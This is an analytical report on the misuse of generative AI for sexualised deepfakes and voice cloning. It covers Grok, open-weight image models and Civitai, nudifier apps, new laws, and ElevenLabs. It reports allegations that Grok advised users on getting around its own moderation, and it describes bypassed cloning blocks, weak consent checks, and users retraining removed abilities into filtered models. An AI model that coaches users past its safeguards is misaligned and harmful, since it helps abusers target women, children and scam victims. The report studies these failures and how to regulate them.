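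The two states say the problem still existed in November. Oregon's complaint cites later tests in which Grok still made sexualised images in some circumstances. Popular AI reports that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the state sued. According to The Record, the complaints also allege that Grok gives users advice on getting around its own moderation. The states have an interest in finding failures, and a few successful attempts don't show how often the block fails.

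Inconsistent results are still a problem, because a user can try again in a few seconds. If a filter stops 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once. To stop a determined user, the company has to notice the repeated attempts and act against the account. SpaceX says it takes action against accounts and notifies the police.

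X was slow to remove existing pictures. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, and nearly 30% were still publicly accessible in posts a week or more later. The percentage is imprecise because the sample is small, but these were suspected child abuse images, and X had promised to remove them. Many also stayed available at separate web addresses after X took down the posts, according to The Record.

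Reports to the CyberTipline from xAI and X rose 88%, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. Oregon treats this as evidence that Grok's safeguards were poor. It may be, but the rise could reflect better detection as well as more abuse, because a company that starts looking harder finds and reports more.

X restricted the most visible use first. Its paywall and its block both applied to pictures that Grok posted in public, while app users could still make similar pictures privately. A company would do this if it cared mainly about how much of the harm outsiders noticed. A more charitable explanation is that X began with public replies because a sexual picture posted under a woman's own photograph, in front of her friends and colleagues, probably does more damage than one that stays on a stranger's phone. That explains the order in which X acted better than why the app still allowed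 such pictures a week after the block.

### Did the images make money?

The surge coincided with heavy use of X. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the previous few days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and the New Year period may have been busy for other reasons. That week, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, against a target of $15 billion. Investors had presumably agreed to most of this before the uproar, so the funding is weak evidence that the uproar didn't bother them.

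SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for potential shareholders, gives later financial results, comparing the first three months of 2026 with the same months of 2025. SpaceX's AI division includes both Grok and X.

| AI division | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $727 million | $818 million | +$91 million |
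| Grok and X subscriptions | – | – | +$177 million |
| Advertising | – | – | –$100 million |
| Legal expenses | – | – | +$33 million |
| Operating loss | $936 million | $2,469 million | +$1,533 million |

It is hard to judge the paywall's effect from the quick growth in subscriptions in the quarter when X introduced it. The increase is measured over a whole year, and subscription revenue had already risen by $365 million between 2024 and 2025. The paywall could also have brought in many subscribers without noticeably changing the revenue figure. If 100,000 people had subscribed on 9 January at $8 a month and stayed until the end of March, they would have added about $2 million, or a little over 1% of the increase.

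The fall in advertising is equally hard to explain. SpaceX attributes it to a rebuild of X's advertising system that briefly disrupted sales. Advertisers may also have disliked appearing beside sexual pictures of non-consenting women. SpaceX warns that objectionable content could drive away users and that advertisers have few long-term commitments to X, but it doesn't connect either warning to this fall. Advertising revenue fell over the quarter despite record engagement in January.

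There is no clear sign of a boycott by users either. SpaceX told investors that Grok's downloads and activity had fallen at times, and attributed this to competitors' new models, its own product updates and changing habits. By the end of March, about 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features. SpaceX put the monthly total for X and Grok together at about 550 million. Without a comparable figure for December, these totals can't show whether people left.

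The $33 million increase in legal expenses could plausibly have come from the episode, though the AI division had other lawsuits to pay for, including one over copyright. The OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), a machine-generated summary on its AI incident monitor, puts SpaceX's reserve for possible litigation losses at over $500 million. The summary links the reserve to Grok's images, but the reserve may cover other cases too.

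Suppose only a tenth of that reserve, or $50 million, was for these images. That is about $17 for each of the three million pictures, or two months of a subscription. By that measure, better checks before launch would have paid for themselves. But before the surge, xAI could not have known that the misuse would become a worldwide scandal. If the same pictures had been made in an app without drawing attention, they might have cost it almost nothing.

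### Bans, investigations and lawsuits

Governments responded within days. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations by 22 January, when Conger and colleagues published their count. Ofcom, which regulates online platforms in Britain, and the European Commission opened inquiries. Several countries banned Grok, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

A ban is the quickest way for a government to make misuse expensive for the company. The company loses revenue from every customer in the country, including the harmless ones, and nobody has to prove how much harm it caused. The Star reported in April that SpaceX had acknowledged to investors that it had already lost access to some markets. Its filing did not make clear whether future action would affect only xAI or could reach the rest of the company. Action against the satellite internet business, which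 brought in $11.4 billion in 2025 against the AI division's $3.2 billion, would be a far more serious threat. SpaceX has some reason to fear this, because in 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the assets of its satellite service over violations of Brazilian law by X, which SpaceX did not yet own.

US lawmakers demanded that Apple and Google remove Grok and X from their app stores. Grok still had an app in November.

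The main proceedings, with their last reported status, were these:

| Who | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities in Britain, Canada and Brazil | Investigations | Under way in April 2026 |
| California's attorney general | Investigation, from January | Under way in April |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | Investigation, from February | Among the risks SpaceX gave investors in April |
| French prosecutors | Inquiry that includes alleged complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material | Musk ignored a summons in April |
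| City of Baltimore | Lawsuit, 24 March | Seeking civil penalties and a court order |
| Private plaintiffs | Class action over childhood photographs turned into abuse material | Before the courts in November |
| Virginia and Oregon | Separate lawsuits, 23 November | Unresolved on 2 December |

Of these, the class action is the most direct way for the people in the pictures to get money from the company. In most of the others, any penalty would go to a government.

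Baltimore was the largest city to sue xAI over the images, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. In its *Complaint* (2026), the City of Baltimore relies on a local consumer protection law and argues that xAI wrongly promoted Grok as a safe assistant for everyday use. Virginia and Oregon, the first states to sue, coordinated their suits and also rely on consumer protection law. SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*.

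Virginia accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards and hiding risks. Oregon makes similar claims and adds that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice. It says Grok lacked protections that the state considers standard in the industry, including adequate testing before release by people trying to break the safeguards, filters on both requests and results, independent evaluation, and monitoring of the tricks that users develop.

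Consumer protection law is an odd fit for harm to outsiders. The Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* presents the suit as one on behalf of the state's millions of X users, whom the company allegedly misled about their safety. A woman who has never used X, but whose former boyfriend uploaded her photograph, was not misled by anything X told its users. Most of Virginia's case isn't about her, even though she may have suffered more than any of those users.

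An advantage of suing over promises is that Section 230, which SpaceX tells investors it relies on, offers less protection against claims about a company's own statements than against claims about users' posts. The disadvantage is that a developer can reduce its exposure by promising less. A company that releases a nudification tool and says nothing about safety might be harder to sue on Virginia's theory than one that promises protection and fails to deliver it. Oregon's claim that the product itself was unconscionable would cover both companies.

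### How large could the penalties be?

Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000, according to Popular AI. The maximum total depends on what a court counts as one violation. Oregon wants each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic counted separately.

If a Virginia court found ten false statements and counted each as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $25,000, which SpaceX's AI division earned in about four minutes in early 2026. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million account holders, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, more than three-quarters of the division's 2025 revenue. Neither maximum depends on how many women and children are in the pictures.

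Both states also want the company to give up any money it gained from violations. In principle, this remedy addresses the incentive more directly, because a company that must hand over what it earned from harmful customers no longer has a financial reason to keep them. But someone has to work out how much it earned. Subscriptions bought to use the image editor might be identifiable from their dates and from what the customers did next. The value of extra traffic on X, or of Grok's reputation for permissiveness, would be much harder to establish.

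The states are also asking for court orders to stop the alleged practices, and the orders could matter more than the money. SpaceX might be able to satisfy an order to stop misleading people with more careful marketing. But an order to block sexual edits of real people in every version of Grok would close the gap that both the paywall and the January block left open.

In May 2026, SpaceX was still warning investors that Spicy mode, a sexual feature of Grok, presents "heightened risks", including damage to the company's reputation, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Since the company could withdraw the mode, the warning suggests that it expected the benefits to outweigh those risks.

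### Whose fault is it?

SpaceX blames the users. In a statement on the day of the state lawsuits, it said that those who tried to make such images had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said that it had promptly tightened its protections earlier in the year and was still adjusting them as abusers changed tactics. It added that people who try to make sexual images of children should be prosecuted. xAI has also sued some of its users.

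This argument has some merit. The users chose the victims, and many of them must have known that the women had not agreed. Someone who gets around a filter to make sexual pictures of a child is more to blame than the company whose filter failed. Punishing such people also discourages them from moving to another tool, which a block on Grok alone cannot do.

The statement is hard to accept as an account of what happened in January. Grok posted between 1.8 and 3 million sexualised pictures publicly from its own account in under two weeks, and very probably only a small share of them came from people aggressively breaking through safeguards. The statement is more defensible if read narrowly, because it refers to *explicit* images of real people. Both counts include pictures of people in swimwear, and X did not announce its block on revealing clothing until 14 January. On that reading, Grok's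 safeguards may have stopped much of what they were meant to stop, but xAI had set them to allow pictures that a great many women regarded as abuse.

Suing users is also impractical at this scale. Even if each offender had made 100 pictures, three million pictures would mean 30,000 offenders, many of them using false names or living abroad. Some would be children, who rarely have money to pay damages. Most offenders would never pay damages in practice because suing them wouldn't be worthwhile.

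The company, by contrast, was involved in every request. SpaceX told investors in June that it may lack insight into, or control over, how third parties use its AI technologies. In November it said its classifiers screen every prompt before Grok generates an image and then check every result. If the November statement is accurate, the company checks each picture before the user sees it, and can block one far more easily than a court can punish the person who requested it.

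## Downloadable image models and undressing apps

X could, in a single day, stop Grok's account from undressing real people because the model ran on the company's own computers. A company that publishes an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download, can't do this. It chooses the pictures the model learns from and can attach a licence that forbids some uses, but after release it can't see what people make with the model, stop them from altering it, or take back the copies.

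A developer earns no subscription from a free download, so it loses little by shutting out a misuser. But it also has little to fear from misusers, because the victim of a picture made on a home computer can seldom prove which model produced it. The developer also has no way to check its users.

Altering an image model takes little time or equipment. People usually do it by adding an *adapter*, a small file that changes what the model draws. Training an adapter adjusts only small matrices added to the model's layers and leaves the original parameters unchanged. If the training pictures all show one woman, the model can then draw her in any scene a user describes. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found guides and tutorials for making an adapter from as few as 20 photographs in about 15 minutes, using a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

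### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stable Diffusion, which the British company Stability AI backed and released in 2022, was the first image model of its quality that people could run at home. Version 2.0 followed that November. Stability AI trained it on pictures from LAION-5B, a huge public collection of images from the web, after using a filter to remove adult content, according to Geek News Central (2022). The new version was worse at drawing celebrities and imitating named artists. Fortune (2022) reports that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed these changes to a new way of encoding and retrieving data, not to filtering.

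Mostaque told users that Stability AI had to choose between stopping people from making images of children and stopping them from making pornography. A model that can generate both can combine them, even if its training data contained no images of abuse. The company chose to stop the pornography.

Many users were angry. The Decoder reported that a moderator of Unstable Diffusion, an online group for AI-generated erotica, argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from painting certain things. Other users expected worse pictures in general, because so many good ones had been removed from the training data. But one person quoted by Creative Bloq told the others not to panic: "you'll be able to generate your favorite celeb naked soon". Mostaque told critics that they could train the model on sexual pictures themselves.

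Stability AI loosened the filter within weeks, in version 2.1, released in December 2022. It said the original filter had wrongly classified many ordinary photographs as adult, which left too few people in the training data and made the model worse at drawing them. This error is the downloadable model's equivalent of a chatbot's false refusal, but a false refusal affects one customer, who can rephrase the request, while an overly strict training filter makes the model worse for everyone who wants a picture of a person.

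Many people kept using the older model, version 1.5. It had come out only a month before 2.0, so a long head start can't explain its popularity. In January 2025, Wagner and Cetinic listed the 30 most downloaded adapters on Civitai, the largest site for sharing modified image models (*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, 2025). At least 22 were for version 1.5, and none was listed for 2.0 or 2.1.

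The filter on sexual images was probably only part of the reason people stayed with version 1.5, since version 2.0 had also lost celebrities' likenesses and artists' styles. Adapters then made switching harder because they work only with compatible models. Each new adapter for version 1.5 gave people another reason to stay with it.

Withdrawing the old version did not work either. Researchers at Stanford had called it the most popular model for generating explicit images and wanted such models withdrawn. Runway, the New York company that had published it, removed its copy in August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Some months later, Hawkins and colleagues found that version 1.5 was still being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models. Other people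 had copies and could upload them again.

Something similar has since happened with video. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected about 24,000 AI-made sexual images and videos from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, where people post photographs and ask others to undress the person shown. A commercial detector, used to guess which model had made each item, attributed two-thirds of the videos to Wan, an open-weight model whose developers say they removed all inappropriate content from its training data. Users had trained the missing abilities back in. Filtering the training data makes more work for the first person who retrains the model, but thousands of others can then download the result.

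The licence works better, but only on companies. On 31 July 2025, Stability AI banned the use of its models for sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site was removing Stability AI's core models from its own image generator to comply. An identifiable business can lose a lawsuit over a licence, but Stability AI would not know if someone with a copy of version 1.5 on his laptop ignored the new terms.

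### Civitai's models of real people

Civitai opened in November 2022. Two years later, it had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month, and its investors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Visitors could download models and adapters, or generate images on the site by paying in a virtual currency called Buzz.

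Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute measured how many of these models copied real people. They used Civitai's data interface to list every model that its creator had tagged "Celebrity", and found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Creators uploaded almost 2,400 of them in December 2024 alone. Not all the targets were famous; one was an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

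To find out who the targets were, the researchers took a different sample of models from Civitai and Hugging Face, all based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open-weight family. They left out rarely used models and labelled 15,349 by hand. Of these, 2,083 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. On Civitai, models of women accounted for 98% of the downloads in this group.

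These figures count models, not the images people made with them. The researchers made no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and nobody knows how many images people made with the 14.9 million downloads or how many were sexual. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only about 0.2% "nude". They had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people on its site, though it did not prohibit the models themselves. Someone could upload a model of an actress with a few non-sexual sample images, and Civitai's rules did not cover what other people made with it on their own computers.

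Creators earned almost nothing from the "Celebrity" models. Users had tipped them about 1.5 million Buzz in all, worth $1,500, or a hundredth of a cent per download. Civitai also let users post paid requests, called bounties. Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323, or about 7%, asked for a real person's likeness. Sexual material in general mattered far more to the site. Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of posted images rated not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

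### The card companies step in

Civitai changed its rules in the spring of 2025 because it was about to lose card payments. In April it banned content showing incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It kept the models of real people but stopped creators from earning money on them and made them harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. These changes were not enough to keep card payments, and in May Civitai told users that from the 23rd they could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by credit card (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*).

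On 22 May, the day before the cut-off, Civitai banned all likenesses of real people. According to Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", and the site had to complete it that week. The announcement also mentions the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law on intimate images that President Trump had signed three days earlier. But neither law required a website to delete image models that week, so the payment companies were very probably the immediate cause.

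The women in the pictures had no contract with Civitai, and few could have afforded to sue. The payment companies' threat worked because they could stop most of Civitai's sales at once, which put the whole business at risk over content that probably brought in only a small part of the revenue. Civitai stopped allowing depictions of real people but kept most of the other pornography.

The ban was also broad, covering every depiction of a real person, even fully clothed, and fan art of Indiana Jones if he looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai deleted models of Vladimir Putin, whom people might reasonably want to mock. A narrower rule would have spared satire and portraits, but Civitai would have had to judge what each model was for. It said it hoped to restore models of people who could be shown to have consented.

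Civitai has published no revenue figures, so its losses are uncertain. It deleted at least 50,000 models of real people and went about five months without ordinary card payments. The processor Stripe then agreed to serve a version of the site called Civitai Green, which opened in October. In *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), Civitai says its new moderation system persuaded compliance partners and turned from a cost into "a competitive advantage". Civitai has an interest in saying so, but Stripe did return, which suggests that a site can recover much of what it loses by restricting misuse if a business partner requires the restrictions.

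Many Civitai users had moved their models to a competitor, Tensor.Art. In July, Tensor.Art also temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models and, like Civitai, blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. It is harder for users to move restricted models to another site when that site depends on the same few card companies.

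### Where the models went

Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models, and other users copied the models during that time. Hundreds of people organised the copying on the chat service Discord, and some shared a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the copies generic names such as "Test model", so that searching for an actress's name would not find them. A separate archive site identified each file. In *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, a 404 Media reporter traced more than 5,000 of the deleted models using a list from Wagner and Cetinic.

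Later researchers also found many banned models still in circulation. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models advertised for uses that the sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content and copyrighted characters.

| Who counted | What they started from | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 404 Media | At least 50,000 models of real people that Civitai deleted | Over 5,000 copies on Hugging Face |
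| Wang and colleagues | 8,318 prohibited or restricted models listed on an archive site | 997, or 12%, banned from Civitai but still available |
| Cui and colleagues | Sexual models that 4chan users linked to on an archive site | 63% deleted by the original host at least once but still available |

Cui and colleagues started from links that still worked, so they could not have seen a model that had disappeared completely. The 63% is therefore not the share of deleted models that survive, and neither is the 12%. Only the 404 Media count starts from the deleted models, and it suggests that about one in ten had reappeared on Hugging Face at that point. The true share that survives is higher, since people were still uploading and some copies will have gone elsewhere or stayed on private computers.

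Wang and colleagues also describe a "mass migration" to the archive site on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Nearly four-fifths of the archive's models in their April data arrived that day. It seems unlikely that so many creators made the same decision within 24 hours. A few archivists copying in bulk would produce the same pattern, in which case the models were backed up but their makers and users had not necessarily left Civitai. The number of new prohibited or restricted models on Civitai itself barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. These counts are weak evidence about the effect of the likeness ban, however, because only 4% of the models in the study depict real people.

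There is better evidence that the ban reduced the supply of new models. For *It Takes a Forum* (2026), Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues read 282,154 comments posted over five and a half months, between June and November 2025, in a 4chan thread for making fake nudes. They found 156 adapters, targeting 141 female celebrities. Creators had uploaded an average of about 1,300 "Celebrity" models a month to Civitai between the site's opening and the end of 2024. The comparison is imperfect because 4chan users also shared files privately and many Civitai models were not for sexual use. But the gap is so large that the ban probably reduced what a newcomer could easily find. Medeiros and colleagues regard this as proof that hosting companies can act effectively.

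The benefit probably went mostly to celebrities. Training an adapter takes a couple of dozen good photographs, which are easier to find for an actress than for a classmate. Newer methods need only one, so removing a model of Scarlett Johansson doesn't protect a schoolgirl whose classmate has her yearbook photograph. Cui and colleagues classified 56% of the people in their 4chan material as not being celebrities, though their classifier was right only 88% of the time in a test. SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion for which people have made many celebrity adapters, accounted for 36% of the celebrity images but 18% of the others.

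Hugging Face could remove many of the remaining copies with little effort. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archived files to just 424 accounts. Hugging Face could also find exact copies by comparing its files' digital fingerprints with Civitai's known fingerprints for the deleted models, without inspecting any pictures. Uploaders could avoid detection by changing the files slightly, but most have had no need to. Hawkins and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's content policy prohibits content published without the consent of the people it represents. The company did not answer 404 Media's questions. The files earn it little, and nobody who could cut off its payments had complained.

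### The business of nudification apps

Most people who want a fake nude upload a photograph to a website or app rather than train a model themselves. The first few pictures are often free. After that, these *nudifiers* sell subscriptions or tokens, which some of them call "gems" or "desires", and a picture can cost as little as six cents. The misuse is the whole product, so an operator cannot restrict it and stay in business. Threats to the operator's reputation don't deter it either.

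Estimates of the money involved are rough. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reviewed 85 of these sites and concluded that they were making millions of dollars, in what it believes was the first estimate of their overall turnover. In *Don't Look at This Photograph*, the analytics firm Graphika examined how nudifiers recruit *affiliates*, who earn a share of the revenue from each customer they send. One service claimed that its affiliates had made $2.6 million, but Graphika could not verify this. If the claim is true, the service's sales must have been larger, since affiliates get only a cut.

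Ten leading nudifiers received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator. If one visit in a hundred led to a $10 purchase, those ten sites would take in about $1 million a month. The real purchase rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

That is tiny by the standards of the companies that keep the sites running. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery for 62 of the 85 sites in Indicator's sample, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Apple's and Google's app stores also carried nudifiers, and Meta ran over 25,000 advertisements for them in 2025. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind sexual deepfakes into 11 categories, from training data to search engines and payment processors. It argues that removing one app at a time fails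 because the rest of the system can still support the next one.

Suppliers could afford to lose nudifiers as customers, but they have little financial reason to cut them off. Google, for example, earns nothing directly from a sign-in button. Cutting off a nudifier takes staff time and saves the supplier hardly any money, because the women in the pictures rarely know which companies helped and would struggle to sue them. Publicity temporarily gives suppliers more reason to act. Indicator says in *Exposing nudifier and undress apps* that its reporting led to the removal of thousands of advertisements and contributed to Meta's decision to sue a company behind a network of nudifiers. But it still counted at least 9,156 advertisements for nudifiers on Meta's platforms between 10 September and early December 2025.

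Some suppliers can also hurt a nudifier more than others by leaving. An operator who loses Google sign-in can ask for an email address instead. Losing an app store or card payments is much worse, because a casual customer may not bother to find a website or buy cryptocurrency. American state attorneys general have therefore written to payment companies and search engines about these images. But a nudifier may be harder to pressure into changing than Civitai. Civitai could give up models of real people and win back its card payments, whereas a nudifier that did the same would have nothing left to sell, so its best response is to find a less scrupulous payment processor or hide what it does.

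### The Take It Down Act

The US federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to set up a process for removing them (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images*, 2025). Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to act on a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule (Traverse Legal, *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained*). The duty applies mainly to public sites and apps that carry users' content.

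The Act helps a woman whose fake nude is spreading on a social network, because it gives the network a legal reason to respond to her even if she is not its customer. But she has to find the picture first, and by then other people have seen it. If a man makes the picture with a nudifier and keeps it on his phone, she has nothing to report. The Act does not ban nudifiers. In the two weeks after it passed, Indicator found ten of them with a presence on mainstream platforms, including Apple, Google, Meta, Telegram and X.

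State laws sometimes go further but are often unclear. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 of them and found that several criminalise "creating" such images without saying whether the creator is the user, the app or the company that trained the underlying model. The answer would affect which business has a reason to act.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

An amendment to the EU's AI Act made many of the tools themselves illegal on 2 December 2026. Lawmakers had agreed on it in July, after the outcry over Grok. The ban applies to AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit acts, without "free, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" consent (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). It also covers systems that can generate child sexual abuse material, with very narrow exceptions.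 Nobody may sell, make available or use such a system in the EU.

The ban also covers general image generators and chatbots, unless they have adequate technical safeguards. If a chatbot lacks these, the ban applies only to the part that makes the forbidden images, so the company does not have to withdraw the whole product. Köver cites OpenAI's and Google's filters, which block requests to show a person naked, as examples of existing safeguards, but adds that users can get round them.

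How much the ban covers therefore depends on what "adequate" means. Hardly any generator could stay on the market if tricking it once were enough to make it illegal, but if any filter counted as adequate, a nudifier could stay legal by adding a weak one. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, such a fine could shift the cost of misuse back to the developer in a way the American cases have not yet done. SpaceX's satellite and AI businesses took in $14.6 billion in 2025. A fine of 7% of that would be about $1 billion, roughly a third of the AI division's revenue. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's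 *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

A fine of €35 million could be several times a small nudifier's yearly sales. But an operator who hides behind a shell company outside the EU can't be made to pay, so the size of the fine makes no difference to him. National authorities may also have too few staff to look for him. Germany has given the job to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which reportedly received a little over 40 new posts for all its work under the AI Act.

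The Commission seems to have anticipated this. On the day the ban took effect, it used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifiers off their services. Google, Apple and Meta have offices and revenue in Europe, and they can remove an app even if nobody can identify its owner. This is probably the most promising part of the effort because it gives the suppliers a reason to act when they have no financial one, though it won't stop customers who already know a site's address.

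Open-weight models are harder still to regulate. The new rules treat someone who deliberately modifies one, for example by removing its safeguards, as the developer of a new system, with responsibility for it. This spares the original developer from liability for every later misuse. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned that such liability would hurt open research and leave the market to a few large companies. But the rules also move responsibility from a company that regulators can find to people they mostly can't. Many members of the forums that Medeiros and colleagues studied knew about the laws against these images and were not worried by them. Someone who already has a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and an adapter can keep using them without an app store, card payment or website.

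## Cloned voices and faces: ElevenLabs and Sora

A voice-cloning tool works from a recording of someone speaking, much as a nudifier works from a photograph. A few seconds of audio can be enough, according to Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025). The model behind the tool has learned from many speakers how voices differ. It turns the recording into a numerical description of the voice that captures features such as pitch and accent, then generates speech that matches this description and the text the user types. Some tools can also change a caller's voice into someone else's while he talks, so that he can hold a conversation in that voice.

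The person whose voice a scammer copies and the person who gets the call usually have no part in the sale of the voice-cloning tool. In letters to four voice-cloning companies, released by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan describes a man who took about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families by convincing them that a relative was in trouble. One victim recalled hearing "my son's voice full of terror". The parent lost money, and the son had no say in how someone used his voice. The victims believed the caller had used AI, but the letters don't name a product, and a family can hardly identify one from a phone call.

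### Free clones, then paid ones

ElevenLabs, now one of the largest companies in this market, was tiny when its tool first caused trouble. In January 2023 it announced that it had raised $2 million, and any registered user could clone a voice from a sample longer than one minute, according to ForkLog. On January 29, 4chan users posted clips in which copies of celebrities' voices made racist remarks, Vice reported. In one clip, a copy of the actress Emma Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf*. Fortune (2023) describes several others.

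The company responded on the Monday by asking the public for ideas. Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused* lists the options it was considering: asking for payment details or an identity document, making users prove their right to a voice by submitting a sample of set text, or withdrawing the tool and checking every request by hand. By Wednesday the company had decided to end free cloning, ban accounts reported for harmful clips and release a tool for detecting AI-generated audio, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023).

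Requiring payment was probably the cheapest of the access controls for ElevenLabs, and the only one that also brought in money. It was still a reasonable response to this abuse, because the company said the clips came from "free anonymous accounts", as PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes* reported. The charge also applied to the whole feature, unlike X's paywall for Grok. But ElevenLabs admitted that charging would not always prevent abuse, and by 2025 a clone cost only $5, too little to deter a professional scammer.

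### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls that used a copy of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. Steve Kramer, a political consultant working for Dean Phillips, had arranged the calls. Phillips, who was running against Biden, denied knowing about them. Kramer allegedly hired a street magician to make the audio, and said he had meant to warn people about the technology, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

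GZERO Media reported that ElevenLabs banned the account behind the audio and in February introduced "no-go voices", a block on cloning certain public figures. The block did not work well at first. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* describes tests in which the tool still cloned Biden's voice and could make it say anything.

The fines went to those who sent the calls. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that transmitted the calls, paid $1 million to settle, half of what the regulator first sought, according to WBUR (2024).

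The FCC (2024) proposed Kramer's fine for *spoofing*, which means making a call appear to come from someone else's number. The regulator treated him as having started the calls, even though others made the audio and dialled the numbers, because he had written the script, picked the number to display and found people to do the rest (reasoning summarised by the law firm Perkins Coie). He could well have faced the same fine for hiring a human impressionist. The case therefore gave callers and carriers a strong reason to be careful, but gave voice-cloning companies almost no reason beyond the bad publicity.

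### Consumer Reports' test of six products

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products for consumers, published the results of trying to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with six products. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only made the researchers tick a box, or make a similar statement, that they had the legal right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew (2025). Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that these four failed to take basic steps. Descript and Resemble AI had slightly better protection, but neither was secure. Descript asked for a recording of someone reading a consent statement, which Consumer Reports said was easy to get around.

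The companies also knew little about their customers. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript opened accounts for anyone who supplied a name and an email address. So Descript made some effort to check consent but did not check identity. ElevenLabs took payment without checking consent.

One company can't solve this alone. If a product requires a spoken consent statement, a scammer can clone the voice with a laxer product and have the clone read the statement aloud. He already has a usable clone by then, so the stricter company has mostly protected itself. The Consumer Reports study acknowledges that open-source cloning tools make the problem harder, since nobody can stop their users from switching off a consent check.

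In its reply to Consumer Reports, ElevenLabs listed customer screening, a "voice CAPTCHA", a no-go list that by then covered hundreds of public figures, and hidden data marking its audio as AI-generated, Biometric Update reported. These safeguards mostly miss the family phone scam:

- The voice CAPTCHA, which checks that the speaker is really the user, guards the company's high-fidelity "professional" clones. When a GZERO Media writer made one, it took a $22 plan and more than ten minutes of recordings. A scammer on a crackly phone line doesn't need that quality and rarely has that much audio. The cheap clone suits him better, and that is the one that needed only a ticked box.
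- The no-go list protects presidents and film stars, but the grandson in a bail scam isn't on it.
- Hidden data in an audio file is no use to a grandmother who hears the voice over the phone.

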